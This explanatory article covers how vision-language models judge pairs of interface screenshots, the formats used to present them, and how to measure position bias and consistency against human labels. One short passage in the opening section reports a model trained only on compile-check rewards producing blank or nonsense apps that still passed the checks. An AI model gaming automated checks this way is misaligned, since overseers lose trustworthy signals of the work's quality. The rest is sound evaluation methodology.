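# How pairs of interface screenshots are shown to vision-language judges, and the biases each format produces

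## What a vision-language judge sees when it compares two interfaces

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers now use VLMs to grade user interfaces by showing them screenshots of two generated web pages or app screens and asking which is better. A model in this role is a VLM judge, and its answer, which can be a tie, is a pairwise verdict. Researchers use these verdicts to rank the models and tools that write interface code. People can do the same job, but more slowly, while a VLM judge needs one model call per verdict. For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) invited 194 professionals and collected 4,075 votes on ten design tools.

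Developers can join the two screenshots into one picture, send them to the judge one after the other, add the mock-up that both designs should match, or show each page alone. The choice matters because the way the designs are presented can affect the judge's verdict. Some judges change their answer when the two designs swap places.

### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a user asks for a booking page for a hair salon, and two models each write the code for one. The judge needs pictures, so a program must first run that code. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a typical pipeline for apps written in React, a widely used JavaScript library for building interfaces. One tool translates the React code into a form that a browser can run. The Chromium browser then loads the page without opening a visible window, and a script saves a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide and 800 high.

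The judge receives the user's request and the two screenshots. Yang and colleagues ask it to consider layout, completeness, visual polish and whether a person could operate the app, and to answer only "A" or "B". They show the judge each pair four times, with each design first in two of them, and take the majority answer. A two-two split counts as a tie.

Compilers and automatic code checkers take almost no compute by comparison. Yang and colleagues trained a model with rewards only for code that passed these checks. About 74% of its apps compiled, but they displayed a blank page. One of these, a crop rotation planner, passed the checks even though its code was repeated nonsense after a plausible opening with a heading and a couple of form fields.

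A screenshot makes that failure obvious, but a language model can also catch it by reading the source code, and adding one was enough to remove the blank pages. Screenshots are more useful for defects that are hard to spot in code, such as crowded spacing or low-contrast text. Yang and colleagues therefore withhold the code from their main screenshot judge, so that its score depends only on what is visible.

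### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot shows a page in only one state. If the salon's calendar opens only when the user clicks the date field, the judge sees the field but not the calendar. It also cannot tell whether the "Confirm" button does anything. Benchmarks handle this differently. *FigmaEval* (2026), which scores interface designs produced by AI agents, tells the judge not to assume that a requested feature exists unless the evidence shows it. *LongWebBench* (2026), which compares generated pages with originals, tells the judge to ignore hover effects, animation and other states that a static image cannot show. The salon page would lose credit for its hidden calendar under the *FigmaEval* rule, while a judge following the *LongWebBench* rule would ignore the calendar.

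The judge also cannot see content below the captured area. An 800-pixel capture stops at the end of the first screen, so a price list further down the salon page has no effect on the verdict. *LongWebBench* captures the full length of each page. *AesCode* (2026) uses a fixed-size image and treats it as the complete design, so a card cut off by the lower edge counts as a defect. That rule is sensible if the page had to fit the canvas, but it would penalise an ordinary page for scrolling.

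*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the missing information affects a judge's accuracy on 6,858 pairs of websites. Users had tried both sites in each pair for at least a minute and voted for one. With only the source code, Gemini 3 Flash matched the users' votes 65.6% of the time. Adding a full-page screenshot of the landing page raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of another model operating the site raised it to 69.1%. These gains were modest, and GPT 5.6 Luna did no better with either addition.

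A judge is less reliable when it sees only a screenshot. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares judges with human experts, tested five models with the opening screenshot, the code, or both. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs from the screenshot, 69.6% from the code and 70.3% from both. The other four models also did worst with the screenshot alone. However, the experts had judged both how the pages looked and whether they worked, and a screenshot can't show whether a page works.

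### Four ways to present the designs

The four formats differ in what the judge sees at once and in how many calls they require. The number of calls matters most with many candidates, because ten candidates form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.

A *composite image* is one picture that shows both screenshots side by side, usually with a label on each. A typical prompt is "This image shows page A on the left and page B on the right; which better meets the request?" *VisionQ* (2026) uses this layout for crops from computer-vision papers rather than for interfaces. It arranges two options in a single row, with a letter badge on each crop. Each composite takes one call, so comparing every pair among ten candidates takes 45 calls.

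With *separate images*, the prompt contains two pictures and an instruction such as "The first screenshot is page A and the second is page B; answer with the letter of the better page." The salon example uses this format. The call counts are again one and 45. One design has to come first because a request to a model is an ordered list. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes messages as sequences of image and text blocks and recommends placing images before text.

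*Reference-anchored comparison* also shows the judge the design that the candidates should reproduce, with a prompt such as "The first image is the mock-up; which of the next two pages matches it more closely?" *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild document pages in HTML, sends the reference, candidate A and candidate B in that order. The judge then scores several aspects from 2 (A clearly better) to −2 (B clearly better). This version also takes one call for a pair and 45 for ten candidates. Another version shows the reference with a single candidate, which takes two calls for a pair but only ten for ten candidates. *Vision2Web* (2026) does this when it scores a finished page against its prototype, component by component.

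*Absolute scoring* shows the judge one page and asks for a grade: "Rate this booking page from 0 to 10 for how well it meets the request and how good it looks." The page with the higher score wins. This method needs few calls, since each candidate takes only one, but it has a known weakness. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app generation, notes that the same image can receive different scores on different occasions and that candidates of similar quality often get the same whole number. If both salon pages score 7, the scores don't show which is better. Scores and pairwise verdicts also differ in how often they match human preferences.

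These counts are for one judgment per pair. Judging each pair a second time with the designs swapped raises 45 calls to 90, and the four rounds that Yang and colleagues use would raise the total to 180. A knockout tournament needs fewer calls. *LookBack* (2026) picked the best of five written answers about an image with four comparisons instead of all ten, and ten candidates would need nine. But a knockout produces a winner and no full ranking, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the best design.

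### How the model reads a screenshot

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model represents as lists of numbers. An image has to be converted to the same form, and the first step is to divide it into small squares called patches. Current OpenAI models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and Anthropic's use 28 × 28. A partly filled patch at the edge counts as a whole one, so the salon screenshot becomes 40 × 25 = 1,000 patches for an OpenAI model and 46 × 29 = 1,334 for a Claude model.

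The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the next steps in one openly available family of models. A network called the vision encoder converts the patches into features, which are numbers that represent visual content such as shapes, colours and lettering. A smaller network, the merger, compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token with the same dimensions as the language model's text tokens. The model also encodes each visual token's horizontal and vertical position. The language model processes the visual tokens with the words of the prompt and writes its answer.

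The model compares two screenshots by relating tokens from one design to tokens from the other, not by laying one image over the other as a person might. If the screenshots are separate images, every token of the first design precedes every token of the second. In a composite image, the two designs share one grid, and the model tells them apart by their horizontal position. The two formats therefore give the model different cues about which design is which, even when both contain the same pixels.

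The pixels are not always identical, because large images may shrink before the model processes them. At its "high" detail setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 2,500 patches per image. A full-length salon page of 1,280 × 6,000 pixels would need 7,520, so the system would reduce it to about 57% of its width and height, shrinking 16-pixel text to about 9 pixels. (The "original" setting would keep this page at full size.) Joining screenshots can also shrink them. The GPT-5.6 models at "high" detail fit each image within 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. Two 1,280-pixel-wide screenshots pass through unchanged as separate images, but a composite 2,560 pixels wide shrinks to 80%. OpenAI also warns that its models have trouble with small text and precise locations, which interface comparisons often depend on.

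### What verdicts are checked against

No instrument measures whether a page is well designed, so researchers check vision-language judges against people. They usually report the agreement rate, the share of verdicts that match the human label. Designers disagree with one another a great deal, which makes the labels less reliable and the agreement rate less informative.

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of generated mobile screens, with no option to call a tie. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, only 12.4 percentage points above the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

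Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if labels fell at random in the same overall proportions:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *DesignPref* the observed disagreement was 1 − 0.624 = 0.376. The designers picked each side about equally often, so the disagreement expected by chance was about 0.5. This gives α = 1 − 0.376 / 0.5 = 0.248, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When Peng and colleagues also counted how strongly each designer preferred a screen, alpha fell to 0.104.

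This disagreement among designers limits how often any judge can match their labels. A judge that behaved like another designer would match a given designer's label about 62% of the time. Even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match at most about 77% of individual labels, because some designers disagree with the majority. A judge that contradicts one designer may still agree with several others.

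Agreement also varies with the type of screen. Designers agreed on 72% of comparisons for forms but only about 54–57% for login, camera and media player screens. A booking page is mostly a form, so its labels are probably more consistent than average. Where the designers split almost evenly, their written explanations showed recurring differences of taste, which a judge cannot resolve by examining the screenshots more closely. Some preferred a calm layout and others a dense one that kept more options in view, and they also disagreed about dark themes and decorative images.

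Clearer criteria can make labels more consistent. Li and colleagues had two experts relabel 100 pairs of generated websites that the public had already voted on. With ties allowed, the experts agreed with each other on 65.0% of pairs and with the original votes on only 53.0%. The researchers then added a rubric for each request, a list of yes-or-no checks on what the user wanted, how the page looked and how it behaved. On 50 pairs, agreement reached 92.0% with human-written rubrics and 90.0% with rubrics written by a language model. The researchers used model-written rubrics for the full benchmark, and agreement on a sample of the final labels was 89.7%.

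Most of that improvement concerns ties. With ties excluded, the experts already agreed on 91.3% of pairs without a rubric, and the rubrics raised this only to about 95%. It seems the experts could usually tell which page was better but had no shared standard for when two pages were close enough to call a tie. A rubric also narrows the question, producing firm answers about whether a page meets a list of requirements, which is not quite what the designers in *DesignPref* were deciding.

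The finished benchmark contains 654 pairs. The experts preferred one page in 269 pairs and the other in 276, and they called the remaining 109 ties. A judge that must always answer A or B, like the one in the salon example, would get all 109 ties wrong and could score at most 83.3%.

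## Measuring position bias and consistency

Suppose the judge from the salon example sees page X first and page Y second, and answers "A". A developer swaps the pages, asks again and gets the same answer, so the judge has chosen X once and Y once. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping two candidates cannot change which is better. At least one of the answers must therefore be wrong, and the developer can learn this without any human label.

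One reversal does not prove position bias, which is a systematic tendency to choose the design in a given place, whatever its content. The judge may be unstable, meaning that order changes its verdicts but favours neither place overall. Its answers may also vary at random, because language models usually sample their words and can answer the same question differently each time. Or the designs may be equally good, so a judge that has to answer A or B must choose arbitrarily.

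A developer needs more than one pair, and sometimes more than two calls per pair, to tell position bias, random variation and real ties apart. With position bias, the judge chooses one position more often than the other over many pairs. Repeating a question without swapping the screenshots reveals random variation. Recognising a real tie requires human labels that include ties, and the judge can report one only if the prompt allows it.

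### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

In the simplest case, the judge sees every pair in both orders and must pick one design each time, and people have decided which design in each pair is better. Each pair then has one of four outcomes. The following counts are for an invented judge and 100 pairs.

| Outcome over the two orders | Symbol | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better design both times | R | 45 |
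| Picks the worse design both times | W | 15 |
| Picks the first place both times | F | 10 |
| Picks the second place both times | S | 30 |

With N for the number of pairs, the main measures are:

Consistency = (R + W) / N

Consistent accuracy = R / N

Order-averaged accuracy = (2R + F + S) / 2N

Share of verdicts for the second place = (R + W + 2S) / 2N

*G-FOCUS* (Jeon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines consistency and consistent accuracy this way for 300 pairs of real interfaces. Companies had already tested both versions of each interface on live users, so every pair has a known winner.

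The invented judge has a consistency of 60% and a consistent accuracy of 45%. Its order-averaged accuracy is (90 + 10 + 30) / 200 = 65%. It picks the screenshot in the second position in (45 + 15 + 60) / 200 = 60% of its verdicts.

These measures are linked. When the judge picks the same place in both orders, it is right exactly once, because the better design occupies that place in one order and not in the other. Every reversed pair therefore adds half a point to order-averaged accuracy, and every consistently right pair adds a full point. The reversed pairs make up a share of 1 − consistency, so:

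Order-averaged accuracy = consistent accuracy + (1 − consistency) / 2

For the invented judge, order-averaged accuracy is 45% + 40% / 2 = 65%. Readers can also use the formula to recover consistency when a paper reports only the two accuracies. Order-averaged accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often a judge reverses its verdict. A judge could score 65% without ever reversing a verdict, or by being right on 30 of 100 pairs and choosing by position on the other 70.

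### Which place the judge favours

Jeon and colleagues describe consistency as a measure of unbiasedness, but it only counts reversals and ignores their direction. The share of verdicts for each place supplies the direction. A consistent pair gives one verdict to each place, so only reversed pairs can move the share away from 50%:

Share for the second place = 1/2 + (S − F) / 2N

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, calculate these shares for judges of text and treat a large departure from 50% as a symptom of bias. They also use the shares to reweight verdicts. For this test, the judge must see every pair in both orders. If it saw each pair only once, the first position might win more often just because more of the better designs were there.

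*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the distance from 50% as a single number. On text answers, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The invented judge would score only 0.10, but 30 of its 40 reversals favour the second place, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 450 tries.

A score near zero does not mean the judge is consistent either. If the 40 reversals had split 20–20, the score would be exactly zero, but the judge would still contradict itself on 40 pairs. Reporting F and S separately is safer. *BayesJudge* (2026) does something similar for summaries of text. It lists 794 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the last place in both orders and one in which it picked the first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, a much weaker lean toward the last place.

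The position a judge favours can also change with the prompt. Zarei and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to compare summaries of news articles. When the article came before the summaries, the model picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article at the end, those figures were 7% and 26%. A bias measurement therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and a developer who rearranges the prompt has to measure the bias again.

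### What a judge with no judgment would score

| Judge | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Order-averaged accuracy | Share for second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first place | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks the first place on half the pairs, the second on the rest | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The invented judge | 60% | 45% | 65% | 60% |
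| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A judge that flips a coin picks the same design in both orders 50% of the time and the better design in both orders 25% of the time. That 50% is the lowest consistency to expect from any judge that ignores order. Suppose a judge picks design X with probability p on every call, wherever it appears. The judge picks the same design twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is one half and higher for every other value.

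Consistency below 50% points to a systematic lean, provided the sample is large enough. On 100 pairs, the consistency of a judge that picks at random has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so 45% would be unremarkable, but 35% would be hard to explain by chance. The lean nearly always shows in the share of verdicts that go to each position too, although a judge like the one in the third row of the table could lean in opposite directions on different pairs, and these leans could cancel out in that share.

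A judge can be more than 50% consistent and still have a position bias. The invented judge is 60% consistent and favours the second position. A judge could even reach 80% by getting the easy pairs right and choosing the second screenshot in every hard pair, and the hard pairs often decide a close ranking.

Low consistent accuracy is also easy to mistake for random guessing. Out of 100 pairs, a judge might be right in both orders on 25, wrong in both orders on 15, and pick whichever screenshot comes second on the other 60. Its consistent accuracy is 25%, the same as random guessing. But among the 40 pairs where its verdict stays the same after the swap, it is right on 62.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This judge can detect some differences in quality, but position usually overrides them.

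### Why accuracy in one order can mislead

The invented judge would be right on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs if the better design always came second, but on only 45 + 10 = 55 if it always came first. A developer who tested only one order would conclude that the judge was good or poor, depending on the order, and could not detect the bias from that result.

A real judge's accuracy can differ far more between orders. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on the interface pairs from Jeon and colleagues. It was right 33.9% of the time when the winning interface came first and 89.8% of the time when the winning interface came second.

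The order in which a benchmark stores its answers can inflate the score of a position-biased judge. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a set of paired text answers, puts every correct answer in position A, so a judge that always chose A would score 100% on the unmodified file. They avoided this by randomising the position of each correct answer. Randomising gives a fair estimate of accuracy averaged over both orders, but if the judge sees each pair only once, nobody can calculate its consistency.

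### Separating order effects from sampling noise

A judge can reverse its verdict after a swap even if order has no effect on its choices. If it picks page X on 80% of calls regardless of the page's position, two calls agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The other 32% of swaps would look like order effects, but repeating the prompt unchanged would reverse the verdict just as often.

The right comparison is therefore between agreement across a swap and agreement across repeated runs in the same order. Let a be the probability that the judge picks page X when it comes first, and b the probability when it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, the difference is:

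Agreement on repeats − agreement after a swap = (a − b)²

Suppose the judge picks X 90% of the time when X is shown first and 50% of the time when it is shown second. Two calls with the same order then agree 66% of the time, averaged over both orders, while two calls with opposite orders agree 50% of the time. The gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from order and equals the square of the difference between the two pick rates, 0.4². If order has no effect, the two rates are equal and there is no gap.

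Zarei and colleagues ran this kind of check on judges of news summaries, sending identical prompts in three separate passes. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between passes but reversed 45–47% of pairs when the order was swapped, so almost all of its reversals came from order. GPT-OSS-120b reversed only 21–26% of pairs, but it also changed 14.9% of its verdicts between passes, so sampling noise could account for more than half of its reversals. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts still varied because it samples during its reasoning.

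Some experiments mix order effects with random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two models to compare each of 29 pairs of text answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. Yagubyan also shuffled the order between trials, so this figure can include order effects. Similar terms can also refer to different measures. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of repeated trials that depart from the majority, whereas the "position flip rate" in Norman and colleagues is the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped.

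Repeated runs cannot replace swapping the order, because a judge that always answers "A" gives the same result on every run. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across runs, even though they had the two largest position biases of the 21 judges tested.

The wording of the prompt must also stay fixed when the screenshots are swapped, because otherwise a developer cannot tell whether the order or the wording changed the verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) distinguishes between inconsistency when a prompt is repeated, which comes from how the model samples, and inconsistency when it is reworded, which comes from the prompt.

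### Ties and more than two options

If the judge can answer "tie", it can also give a tie in both orders, or a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues count a double tie as consistent and a single tie as a disagreement. They also report the share of pairs with a consistent winner, because a judge that called every pair a tie would count as fully consistent but be useless for ranking.

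Allowing ties also changes the chance baselines. A judge that picks "A", "B" or "tie" with equal probability has a consistency of one third. If every pair has a real winner, its consistent accuracy is one ninth, or 11.1%, and its accuracy is 33.3% when a tie counts as wrong. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) awards half a point for a tie, which brings the random judge's accuracy back to 50%.

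In practice judges do not use the three answers equally often. If a random judge says "tie" with probability t and otherwise picks either place equally often, its consistency is:

t² + (1 − t)² / 2

If a judge calls a tie with probability t and otherwise picks a design at random, its expected consistency is 50% when t is 0, a minimum of 33.3% when t is one third, and 81.5% when t is 0.9. High consistency may therefore mean only that the judge calls a lot of ties. Ties also break the formula linking consistency to order-averaged accuracy, because it counts every inconsistent pair as half correct. A judge that answers "tie" in one order and picks the worse design in the other scores zero on that pair if ties count as wrong.

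Offering a tie option can make a judge look better on one measure and worse on another. When Zarei and colleagues let GPT-5-mini call a tie, with the article placed first, the share of pairs on which it chose the same position in both orders, and so reversed its preference, fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But it called a tie in only one order on a further 26.4% of pairs, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Adding an option can change a judge's other answers even if the judge almost never uses it, so results from prompts with and without a tie option are not directly comparable.

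Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in reversed pairs were about as similar in wording as those in consistent pairs (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means the closest match). Similar wording does not prove equal quality, but the result does not support dismissing reversals under forced choice as hidden ties between unusually similar summaries.

Showing more than two designs at once lowers the baselines further. With four designs and no ties, a random judge is right 25% of the time, picks the same design in two different orders 25% of the time, and has a consistent accuracy of 6.25%. Randomly reshuffling the designs keeps the first one in first place 25% of the time, so a judge that always picks the first place would appear 25% consistent, the same as a random judge. Rotating the designs so that each occupies every place once avoids this. Over the four calls, a judge that always picks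 the first place chooses four different designs, while a random judge picks the same design all four times with probability 4 × (1/4)⁴, or about 1.6%.

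## Two separate images in one prompt

When judges receive the two screenshots as separate images, the effect of swapping their order varies widely between tests. Most judges reverse their verdict on more than half of the pairs when comparing small changes to real pages, usually because they pick the second screenshot both times. Judges that also read the source code keep the same verdict on 83–90% of pairs when comparing whole pages built by two different models.

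### How the prompt names the images

Developers can label each image by putting a short line such as "Page A:" before it. Without labels, the judge has to match names to images by their order, as in the prompts Jeon and colleagues wrote for *G-FOCUS*. Those prompts explain that the two screenshots are versions of the same page, give the company, its industry and the type of page, and ask for the answer "First" or "Second".

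If the images are labelled A and B, "A" refers to the other page once the images are swapped. A judge that answers "A" both times may favour either the first position or the letter A.

*When the Judge Acts* (2026) separates these explanations for a Qwen model that picks the best of several candidate images, none of them interfaces. If the model had chosen evenly, it would have picked the first image 27.8% of the time. When two-character codes unrelated to order replaced the letters, it picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, so the letters were not the cause. Asking for a full ranking that starts with the winner might also nudge the model towards the first image, but it still picked that image in 44.8% of calls when the prompt asked only for a choice.

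### What each screenshot's tokens can draw on

Most language models process a prompt from left to right. Each token updates its representation with information from other tokens, a step called attention. A rule called the causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. In simplified form, the update for token i is:

New information for token i = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here vⱼ is the information available from token j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives it. The model calculates the weights from how well the two tokens match:

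wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), with the lower sum over all m ≤ i

The symbols q and k stand for lists of d numbers that the model computes from each token. The weights for one token add up to 1.

Suppose each salon screenshot becomes 1,000 tokens. The last token of the first page can draw on that page's 1,000 tokens and any text before them, while the last token of the second page can draw on all 2,000. The model's representation of a button on the second page can therefore reflect how that button differs from the one on the first page, but its representation of the first page doesn't depend on the second.

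The model generates its verdict after both images, so the verdict can still draw on both pages. If the question also comes after the images, the model encodes both pages before it reaches the question, so neither page's representation can depend on the question.

### How an image's place affects what a model reads from it

*Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this one-way flow affects a model's answers. The researchers first shuffled the images in questions whose correct answer does not depend on image order. About 25% of GPT-4o's answers differed between the best and worst shuffles, as did nearly 30% of the answers from most of the open models.

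They then gave each model 5, 10, 15 or 20 everyday photographs and asked the same question about every one, such as how many cats it contains. The model had to return a list with one answer per image, so the researchers could calculate accuracy at each position in the sequence. They reshuffled each set four times so that the harder photographs wouldn't always be in the same positions.

The open models did best on the last images. With ten images, OpenFlamingo was right 51.8% of the time on the first and 59.7% on the last. With twenty, it was right 36.8% of the time on the first, barely above the 34.5% expected from guessing, and 50.2% on the last. GPT-4o did well on the first and last images and worse on those in the middle.

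To find out why accuracy varies with an image's position, Tian and colleagues changed the causal mask in open models so that each image could attend either only to itself or to every other image. Both changes made accuracy more even across positions, which is good evidence that one-way attention between images causes much of the unevenness. Both also lowered accuracy, probably because the models had never trained with such masks. The researchers propose blending one-way and two-way attention to correct the unevenness.

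This experiment measured how well models read photographs, with at least five images at a time, and the models were not asked for a preference. A judge could read both salon pages equally well and still favour one position, so the link between one-way attention and position bias in pairwise verdicts remains a conjecture.

### Small changes to real pages

The 300 interface pairs from *G-FOCUS* form a benchmark called WiserUI-Bench. An A/B test determined the winner of each pair by showing each version of a page to a random share of users and counting how many took the desired action, such as signing up. The judge has to pick the winner. Many changes are small. One test added a security badge, another enlarged the "Add to Cart" button, and a third put the parts of a search bar into a single wide box.

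In the first version of the work, from May 2025, Jeon and colleagues reported these results for models that received the pair and a plain question:

| Model | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.67% | 24.67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.00% | 21.33% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 32.67% | 14.67% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 25% |

All three models date from 2024. Their consistency is far below the 50% expected from coin flips, and even GPT-4o's figure, measured on 300 pairs, is about five standard deviations below it. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, but the random variation this adds cannot explain such low consistency, so position must have decided many of the verdicts.

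Models that reason at length before answering did no better. OpenAI's o1 reached 30.33% consistency and 20.00% consistent accuracy, although it wrote almost five times as many tokens per pair as GPT-4o. LLaVA-CoT, an open model trained to reason in steps, reached 38.67% consistency and 19.67% consistent accuracy.

A revised version, *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested more models and averaged three runs. Bougie and colleagues later added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The revised version reports accuracy separately for pairs with the winner first and pairs with the winner second. These two figures and consistent accuracy are enough to calculate all four outcomes from the previous section. Subtracting consistent accuracy from accuracy with the winner first gives the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first image in both orders.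 The same subtraction from accuracy with the winner second gives the share on which it picks the second image in both orders.

| Model | Right both times | Wrong both times | First place both times | Second place both times | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 1% | 1% | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 10% | 2% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 11% | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 31% | 16% | 3% | 50% | 47% |
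| InternVL-2.5-38B | 35% | 19% | 21% | 25% | 53% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 21% | 17% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 11% | 16% | 44% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 7% | 3% | 59% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 14% | 2% | 58% | 40% |

(Rows may not add to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The two sets of results are not directly comparable because, in the first version, the researchers also marked up the screenshots with OmniParser, a tool that detects interface elements. GPT-4o's consistency is a few points higher in the revised results, while o1's drops from 30% to 17%. The exact figures depend on the set-up, but both models are well below 50% in both versions.

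In the revised results, GPT-5 keeps its verdict on only 38% of pairs when the screenshots are swapped, but it is right on about four-fifths of those. On most of the other pairs, it picks whichever screenshot comes second. This pattern differs from random guessing, although Jeon and colleagues describe consistent accuracy in these results as near random.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no less biased than GPT-4o. When shown each pair in both orders, each model picks whichever screenshot comes second both times on nearly 60% of pairs, and almost never picks the first both times. Newer models have since replaced these two, so the figures may not hold for a judge that a developer would choose today.

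InternVL-2.5-38B reverses its verdict on 47% of pairs when the images are swapped, but the reversals split almost evenly between favoring the first image and favoring the second, which looks more like instability than position bias. It has the highest consistent accuracy in the table, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 have higher order-averaged accuracy.

Training a model for the task seems to reduce position bias without removing it. Bougie and colleagues trained a Qwen model on human judgments of interfaces and explanations of those judgments. It was right on 62.1% of pairs with the winner first and 86.4% with the winner second, a gap of 24 points, compared with 56 for GPT-5. If consistent accuracy means the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, the reported 44.3% does not fit these figures. The error rates in the two orders add up to 37.9% + 13.6% = 51.5%, so the model must have been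 right in both orders on at least 48.5% of pairs.

### Does one-way attention explain the lean towards the second image?

The causal mask might help explain these results. The second page's tokens can draw on the first page, so the model may represent the second page more fully and identify more strengths in it. None of these studies tested this explanation by changing the mask of a model that was comparing designs.

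The mask also does not fully explain the bias. The open models in the table all process images from left to right, but they favour different positions. InternVL-2.5-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B favour the first screenshot, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B favours the second. The Qwen judge in *When the Judge Acts* favoured the first image. The same model can also switch, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did when Zarei and colleagues moved the news article to the end of the prompt. Differences in training and in the wording or layout of the prompt probably determine which position a model favours.

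When shown each WiserUI pair in both orders, GPT-4o picked whichever screenshot came second both times on 58% of pairs, and whichever came first on 2%. The photograph test would predict little difference between the two positions, because GPT-4o read the first and last images well and had trouble with the middle ones. That test used five images, and results may differ with two, but the comparison suggests that a model can favor the image in one position without reading it more accurately.

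### Pages built by two different models

*WebDevJudge*, the benchmark of 654 pairs by Li and colleagues, reports much milder bias. Two models built each pair of pages from the same request. Every judge received the request and the source code of both pages. Judges that accept images, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, also received the opening screenshot of each page, but DeepSeek-V3 did not because it reads only text.

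The test for position bias used two prompts. The direct prompt asked the judge to declare a winner or a tie. The scoring prompt asked it to grade both pages from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, and the page with the higher total won if it led by more than one point.

| Judge | Prompt | Consistency | Favoured first place | Favoured second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
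| Claude Sonnet 4 | Scoring | 87.9% | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 83.3% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Scoring | 85.2% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 84.1% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Scoring | 83.5% | 7.3% | 9.2% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the last two columns must also include any pairs that the judge called a tie in only one order. The figure for each position is therefore not quite the share of pairs in which the judge picked that position in both orders.

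GPT-4.1 has the clearest bias. With the direct prompt, it favoured the second page in nearly all of its inconsistent pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no real lean with that prompt, since 5.7% and 4.7% differ by only about six pairs, but it leaned towards the second page when it had to give scores. DeepSeek-V3 leaned clearly towards the first page with the direct prompt and slightly towards the second when giving scores. The way a prompt asks for the answer can evidently change a model's bias, even on the same pages.

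GPT-4.1's agreement rate changed by only 0.3 percentage points when the researchers swapped every pair, even though it leaned towards the page shown second. The experts preferred the page stored first about as often as the page stored second, so this lean helps on about half of the pairs with a winner and hurts on the other half. Swapping every pair exchanges the two halves, so the overall rate barely changes even though the bias still does harm.

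Putting the better page first in every pair, and then second in every pair, would expose the bias. GPT-4.1's accuracy could differ by up to about 15 points (15.8 − 0.9) between the two arrangements, assuming that it reverses about as often on pairs with a winner as on ties. GPT-5's 56-point gap on WiserUI-Bench should be compared with this difference, not with the 0.3-point change, which measures something else.

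Li and colleagues report that the bias persisted although they told the judges to ignore order. The published scoring prompt includes this instruction, but the published direct prompt does not. GPT-4.1's bias was smaller with the scoring prompt. The instruction or the 13 separate grades might explain this, but the table doesn't show which. Claude Sonnet 4's bias was larger with the scoring prompt.

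The researchers also checked whether the judges reversed mainly on pairs that the experts had called ties. Among inconsistent pairs, ties were no more common than wins for either page, so they do not account for most of the reversals. But ties are only about a sixth of all pairs and could still make up as much as a third of the reversals, which would be about twice their share of the benchmark.

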